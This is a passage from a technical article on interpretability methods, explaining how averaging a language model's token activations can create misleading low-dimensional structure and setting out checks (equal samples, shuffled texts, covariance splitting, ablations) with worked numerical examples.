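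The average over a story can therefore summarize its emotion well without resembling the hidden state at any particular token. Evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of the averages holds up best. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues asked about a dose of a painkiller and changed only the number, so the danger changed while the vocabulary stayed almost the same. The activity of the emotion vectors changed with the dose. Steering with the vectors also changed which activities the model said it preferred. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering was closely related to how well each vector's activity had predicted the preferences beforehand (r = 0.85). Barenholtz agrees that static word vectors cannot account for results like these.

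### Similarity between concepts depends on the baseline

Concept vectors usually come from subtracting one average from another, and the choice of what to subtract can decide how similar two concepts appear. Barenholtz describes earlier work that built a "pain axis" in 25 language models by subtracting the average of several control categories from the average of sentences about pain. The controls included fear and negative emotion, and the pain direction had cosine similarities of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. This seemed to show that the models represent pain as distinct from distress.

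When the same researchers measured all three concepts against a common neutral baseline, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain had looked nearly unrelated to fear largely because subtracting an average that contained the fear sentences had removed much of what the two share. Barenholtz found the same dependence on the baseline in averaged static word vectors. A small distinct component remained in both cases.

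The Assistant Axis also depends on a baseline, the mean of the fully played roles, so a different list of roles would change the axis somewhat. This matters most when researchers compare axes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built an axis in each of 30 languages other than English and compared each with the English axis in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

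Random error in the averages would lower these similarities even if the true axes were identical, but here we can estimate how much. Two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the errors are independent, the observed similarity is approximately the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of these two agreements. The corrected value for Swahili is

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41.

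So noise accounts for very little of the difference. But repeating the runs cannot reveal an error that recurs in every run. For example, if role-played answers are longer than default answers in one language but not in another, that mismatch would affect the two axes every time. A second extraction method led to the same findings, but a recurring mismatch in the answers could affect both methods.

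Axes that are not parallel can also represent something similar. The study matched each axis with word-related directions, and the best match was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in the other four. There is good evidence that the averages differ between languages, but it does not establish that the model has a separate assistant persona for each language.

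### Similarity between models and layers

The cosine similarity of mean-pooled vectors depends on text length, as Mitra and Kumar found. They recommend reporting text lengths, comparing texts of matched length, and checking results with more than one measure. They also recommend linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which they call length-invariant. It compares two sets of vectors for the same texts, such as the vectors from two models or two layers. If X and Y are the centred data matrices, with one row per text, then

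CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets have the same geometry up to rotation and scale, and 0 if no direction in one is correlated with any direction in the other. Centring removes the shared mean vector that causes the length effect in Mitra and Kumar's model. (They describe CKA as sensitive to such shifts, but this is true only of a version without centring.)

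However, CKA isn't protected against length if the average vector itself moves as texts get longer, as Liu and Shu found in DeBERTa. Suppose the pooled vectors of two models each have variance 9 along a direction that follows text length, and variance 0.1 in each of 90 other directions. Suppose also that those 90 directions have nothing in common between the models. Then, with enough texts,

CKA = 9² / (9² + 90 × 0.1²) = 81/81.9 ≈ 0.99.

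Two models that share only their response to length look almost identical under CKA, although length accounts for only half of the variance in each. CKA squares the variances, as the PR does, so the one strong direction outweighs the 90 weak ones. The PR in this example is about 4. A high CKA between pooled vectors with a low PR may therefore reflect agreement along only a few directions, which are worth identifying. Matching the lengths of the texts would remove the problem in this example.

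Cheng and colleagues avoided the length problem by using final tokens from passages of equal length. They compared models by checking whether a passage's nearest neighbour in one model is also close to it in another. Agreement was strongest where the models' dimensionality peaks overlapped. With final tokens, though, two passages might be neighbours in both models simply because they end in the same word. Shared final words are less likely to explain the agreement at the peak, where a passage's neighbours are very different from those in the first layer. Objections about averaging therefore do little to weaken the claim that different models share some structure in these layers.

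Layer fusion, which shrinks a trained model by merging layers, gives a more practical test because it requires a profile of the model's activations. In one comparison, profiling with mean-pooled activations led to lower perplexity (better prediction of text) for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, but higher perplexity for Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, 5 percent of the token positions account for 68.4 percent of the variance across positions. A mean weights every position equally, so it may have diluted the few positions that mattered most. This is only a reasonable guess, since the comparison covered three models, but it suggests checking how variance is distributed over positions before using an average to decide which layers to merge.

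### Attention outputs and feature dictionaries

Low-dimensional results can also arise without pooling. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* measured token vectors directly and found that the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60 percent of the full dimensionality. For the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, it is about 90 percent. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is roughly 2,460 directions for attention outputs and 3,690 for the residual stream.

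This difference matters for sparse autoencoders. If the directions in a dictionary start out at random, many of them point largely into parts of the space where attention outputs hardly vary. These features rarely switch on, so training has little chance to improve them. The paper's remedy, starting the directions inside the subspace that attention outputs do use, cut the share of dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent. This is much stronger evidence that low effective rank causes dead features than the earlier correlation, which could have had another cause.

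The same study could not have established this reliably from pooled vectors. The averages of a thousand texts span at most 999 directions, or 24 percent of the space, so attention outputs and the residual stream would both have seemed low-dimensional. Using more texts would remove that limit, but token activations can be high-dimensional even when their averages are low-dimensional.

For the same reason, pooled vectors are a poor guide to the size or starting directions of a dictionary that will be applied to tokens. In the persona results, for example, the components of persona space describe the differences between role averages well, but a dictionary confined to those components would leave 66 to 81 percent of the activation variance in ordinary chat replies unexplained.

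## How can low-dimensional structure be told apart from an effect of averaging?

A low participation ratio (PR) for pooled vectors can mean that the texts really do differ along few directions. It can also come from too few texts, outlier tokens or differences in length. Seven checks help to separate these explanations:

1. Compare one random token per text with one average per text. This rules out a difference in sample size.
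2. Average tokens from different texts. This rules out causes that have nothing to do with which tokens belong together.
3. Average more and more tokens per text. This rules out a value that holds at only one text length.
4. Estimate the covariance between texts and within texts separately. This removes what averaging has failed to cancel.
5. Fix the text length and treat outlier tokens. This rules out length and massive activations.
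6. Publish the covariance spectrum and a second measure. This rules out a conclusion that depends on one formula.
7. Probe the discarded directions, or remove them and run the model. This tests whether they matter.

Removing directions always requires running the model again, so it makes sense to leave that test until the end.

### Equal numbers of vectors

In the worked example with 1,000 coordinates, tokens within a text vary equally in every coordinate, while text means differ in only five. Suppose there are 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each. Taking one random token from each text should give a measured PR of about 274, and averaging the tokens in each text should give about 6.0. Both matrices have 1,000 rows, so sample size cannot explain the difference.

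Now suppose there are only 50 texts, and their means differ equally in all 1,000 coordinates, with the same total variance as before. The PR is about 730 for all 5,000 tokens and about 47 for the 50 averages. It is also about 47 for one random token per text, so the whole drop comes from using 50 rows instead of 5,000.

Unequal samples can reverse a comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues counted clusters in metaphors about time, using 750 answers from their own 15 models and 2,150 answers from 43 models in the study they were re-examining. The larger set seemed to have more clusters (42, against 31 in the smaller set). When they drew subsets of 15 models and 750 answers from the larger set, they found only 16 to 18 clusters.

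### Shuffled texts

The shuffle described earlier averages random handfuls of tokens. A stricter version keeps each token at its original position, so the first token of a shuffled text is the first token of some real text, and so on up to the original length. This breaks up the texts but keeps every effect of position and length. (It needs plenty of long texts, or there will be few tokens to exchange at late positions.)

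Nothing in the worked example depends on position, so the shuffled averages should have a PR of about 274, like the single tokens. If only the real averages have a low PR, the low value comes from differences between texts.

If the real and shuffled averages both have a low PR, the cause is probably something else. Suppose text means don't differ, but hidden states rise by 0.1 per token along one coordinate, and half the texts have 50 tokens and half have 200. With many texts, single tokens have a PR of about 510, while both real and shuffled averages have a PR of 3.6. The one strong direction reflects text length. Averages of randomly chosen tokens wouldn't show this effect, because they have the same expected value at every length.

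Outliers can have a similar effect if the sample of single tokens contains none. Suppose one token in 100, at an unpredictable position, has a massive activation. A sample of 50 random tokens has a 61 percent chance of containing no outliers, and its PR could then be about 45. Averages over 100 tokens would include a mean of one outlier each, but some would include none and others several, so their PR would be close to 1 with or without shuffling.

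*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test called parallel analysis. It cannot replace this shuffle. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate separately and keeps the directions whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those in the shuffled data. This destroys correlations between coordinates but not the grouping of tokens into texts. In the worked example, the text differences lie exactly along five coordinates, so the shuffling would hardly change the spectrum and the test could not pick them out.

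### More tokens per average

The next check is to plot the PR against n, the number of tokens in each average. The same texts should be used at every n, which means leaving out any text with fewer tokens than the largest n. Otherwise, changes in the set of texts also affect the curve.

In the worked example, the PR is 7.2 at 50 tokens, 6.0 at 100, 5.5 at 200 and 5.1 at 1,000, so it is clearly levelling off. There is also a way to estimate the limit without very long texts. Taking the square root of the approximate formula for the PR gives

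√PR_n ≈ √PR_B × (1 + (w/b)/n),

where PR_B is the PR of the underlying text means and w/b is the ratio of within-text to between-text variance. Plotted against 1/n, the square root of the PR is therefore roughly a straight line. Its value at 1/n = 0 is the square root of the limit. The square roots at 50 and 100 tokens are 2.680 and 2.458, so the line reaches 2.236 at zero, and the square of that is 5.0.

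This works if within-text variance is spread over many directions, with little in any one. Correlations between tokens make the line curve unless the averages cover much longer stretches of text than the correlations do. If the participation ratio (PR) is still falling at the longest available length, a researcher should report it with n and not treat it as a property of the texts.

### Two covariances

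We can also estimate the limit directly. Subtract each text's average from its tokens, and use the remaining deviations to estimate the within-text covariance, Σ_W, dividing by n − 1 for each text. The estimated between-text covariance is then

Σ_B ≈ C_pooled − Σ_W/n.

For 1,000 texts of 100 tokens, the first four checks should give these readings in the worked example:

| Check | Comparison | PR of the comparison | PR for real texts |
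|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of vectors | One random token per text | 274 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled texts | Averages of shuffled tokens | 274 | 6.0 |
| More tokens per average | Shuffled averages at 50 and 100 tokens | 274 at both | 7.2 and 6.0, with a limit of 5.0 |
| Two covariances | Within-text covariance | about 990 | 5.0 (between-text covariance) |

Sampling error can give the estimate of Σ_B some negative eigenvalues. It is better to keep them and compute the PR from traces, since setting only the negative ones to zero would bias the total variance upwards.

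Correlated tokens are a more serious problem, because dividing Σ_W by n then subtracts too little. In the earlier variation with 200 tokens per text and 50 slowly varying directions, the PR of the averages was 8.8, and the subtraction only lowers it to 8.2. Split-half estimation, which takes the cross-covariance between the averages of each text's first and second halves, gives 7.2. Using only the first 50 and last 50 tokens lowers the estimate to 6.2, because slow deviations have more time to change between the two stretches. This is still above the true value of 5.

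### Length and outliers

If the shuffled averages also have a low PR, the next things to check are length and outliers. The simplest control for length is to cut all texts to the same length, but this removes content from the longer texts, so it helps to compare the results with those from texts that are naturally of similar length. In models whose attention reaches only backwards, a researcher can cut the stored hidden states. In models such as BERT, later words also affect earlier hidden states, so the researcher has to run the shortened texts through the model again.

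It is best to report results with and without the chosen treatment of outliers, because the treatment can affect one measurement and not another in the same model. Houghton and colleagues did this for rogue dimensions, a few coordinates with outsized values, by measuring grammatical structure before and after rescaling each coordinate. In Pythia 1.4B, rescaling lowered the measured effect of a word's grammatical class from 0.124 to 0.086, while the part specific to a combination of word and class barely changed (0.238 and 0.242). In three smaller BabyLM models, rescaling barely changed either measurement.

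### Repeated trials in neuroscience

Neuroscientists separate two kinds of variance in much the same way. Neurons in the visual cortex respond somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so a picture corresponds to a text and each showing to a token. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mice that saw 2,800 natural images twice. The stimulus drives the variation that recurs in both showings, and the rest is trial-to-trial variation. This study inspired the two-recording correction that Chun and colleagues propose.

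The parallel is imperfect because the second showing repeats the same image, while a second token is a different word. Researchers studying how the brain encodes images can treat variation between showings as noise, but variation between a text's tokens includes information the model needs to predict the next word.

Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n, and described the activity as high-dimensional. A spectrum of exactly that form with 2,800 components has a PR of only 44, although it takes about 1,200 directions to reach 90 percent of its variance. A reader who saw only the PR might have called the same responses low-dimensional.

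Fadanni and colleagues later reanalysed recordings from one of the mice with an estimator that allows for curvature, and they also concluded that the responses are high-dimensional. But spectra are hard to estimate from noisy recordings with more neurons than trials, and *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops new statistical tools for this.

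### The spectrum and a second measure

Publishing the full spectrum lets readers compute whichever covariance measure they prefer. Reporting a second measure also helps, but two measures can agree and both be wrong. Fadanni and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 units to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The expected intrinsic dimension is 2, because two quantities, the time since the start and the angle of the response, should describe nearly all of the network's states.

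Parallel analysis gave an estimate of 7 dimensions and TwoNN gave 7.03, but the agreement was accidental. Parallel analysis counts straight directions, and the network's states lie on a surface that bends through several of them. Small-scale noise raised TwoNN's estimate, which fell to 2.05 when the data were thinned. The estimator that Fadanni and colleagues propose, which uses small neighbourhoods and discards those that are too curved, gave 2.35.

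Any report of the PR should also include a measure of the model's quality, so that readers can recognize damaged models such as the three failed training runs in *Through the Looking Glass*. Those runs had perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5 (lower is better), compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the five successful ones.

### Three levels in a published study

Schaeffer and colleagues' reassessment of the "Artificial Hivemind" is a good model for reporting. The original study claimed that language models give repetitive answers and that different models give similar ones. A single measure for all the answers cannot test these claims separately, so Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology that distinguishes the variety of species within each plot of land from the differences between plots.

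They collected 50 answers from each of 15 models, turned each answer into one vector, and measured diversity at three levels. The within-model value is the average over the 15 models. The between-model value describes the 15 average vectors, one per model. The pooled value describes all 750 answers. The table gives means over twelve topics for the plain prompt, "Write a metaphor about" the topic:

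| Measure | Within models | Between models | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vectors | 50 per model | 15 | 750 |
| Total variance | 0.191 | 0.150 | 0.341 |
| Effective rank | 17.4 | 6.47 | 43.7 |
| PR | 9.3 | 4.59 | 13.8 |

Total variance is additive across the levels, which is how we get the between-model figure of 0.150, about 44 percent of the total. Effective rank is not additive, and its value for all answers is much higher than the other two values combined, which suggests that the models vary along partly different directions.

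It is a coincidence that the PRs add up (9.3 + 4.59 ≈ 13.9). When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the PR was 19.2 within models and about 5.8 between them, but 44.8 for all answers.

The levels also have different sample sizes. Fifteen average vectors span at most 14 directions after centring, so 4.59 is not good evidence that models differ from each other in fewer ways than their own answers do. Adjusting for this with the scaling law for small samples would raise the three PRs to very roughly 11, 7 and 14, which keeps their order but shrinks the gaps. Leftover variance is less of a concern, because after averaging 50 independent answers it would make up only about 0.004 of the 0.150.

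Reporting the levels separately also made the poet prompt's effects clearer. Answers varied more within each model. The models' average answers were no further apart in angle, but they differed along more directions. Length probably doesn't explain these changes, because the poet-prompt answers were about 26 percent shorter than the plain ones.

However, more directions did not clearly mean more ideas. Another language model sorted the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Many answers fitted no common idea, so the count may have missed some new ideas. The extra directions could partly reflect more varied wording.

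### Do the discarded directions matter?

Even if the pooled vectors pass every check and vary mainly along five directions, the other 995 may contain useful information. To test this, a researcher can remove the five and fit a probe to what is left. Rescaling the remaining directions to equal variance first helps, because a regularized probe may otherwise ignore a weak but clean signal. If the probe works, the texts differ in ways that barely affect the PR.

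A researcher can test whether the model uses the discarded directions by replacing each token's values along them with their average and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In the worked example, this would remove about 90 percent of the token variance. Much worse predictions would refute the claim that the model computes in five dimensions, though the text means would still be five-dimensional.

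The result needs to be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. *Through the Looking Glass* used this kind of control for the model's components. Removing 13 selected components changed a prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. The study also measured the effect on the next 512 tokens, which is worth copying because attention can use a hidden state at much later positions.

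A direction with low variance can still matter if a later part of the model uses it. The same study's main model uses only about a quarter of its width, yet a randomly chosen direction could carry a signal from one newly installed component to another. Houghton and colleagues make a similar point about the final layer, where converting hidden states into scores for the next token amplifies some directions more than others. Grammatical class accounted for a larger share of the structure after this step than before it.

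If removing the directions has no effect, that conclusion covers only the texts tested. The model may need those directions for arithmetic or another language.

### Which texts to include

None of these checks can determine which set of texts is the right one. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* averaged neural responses over repeated trials and found that their dimensionality changed systematically with the complexity of the images. Likewise, a thousand court rulings could have a PR of 5 and a thousand pages from across the web a PR of 50, and both results could pass every check.

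The choice of unit matters too. If each book counts as one text, the differences between its chapters are within-text variance, which averaging mostly removes. Counting each chapter as a separate text turns those differences into between-text variance, which averaging keeps, even though the hidden states could be identical. Researchers have to choose the collection and the unit according to the claim they are testing, preferably before computing the PR.
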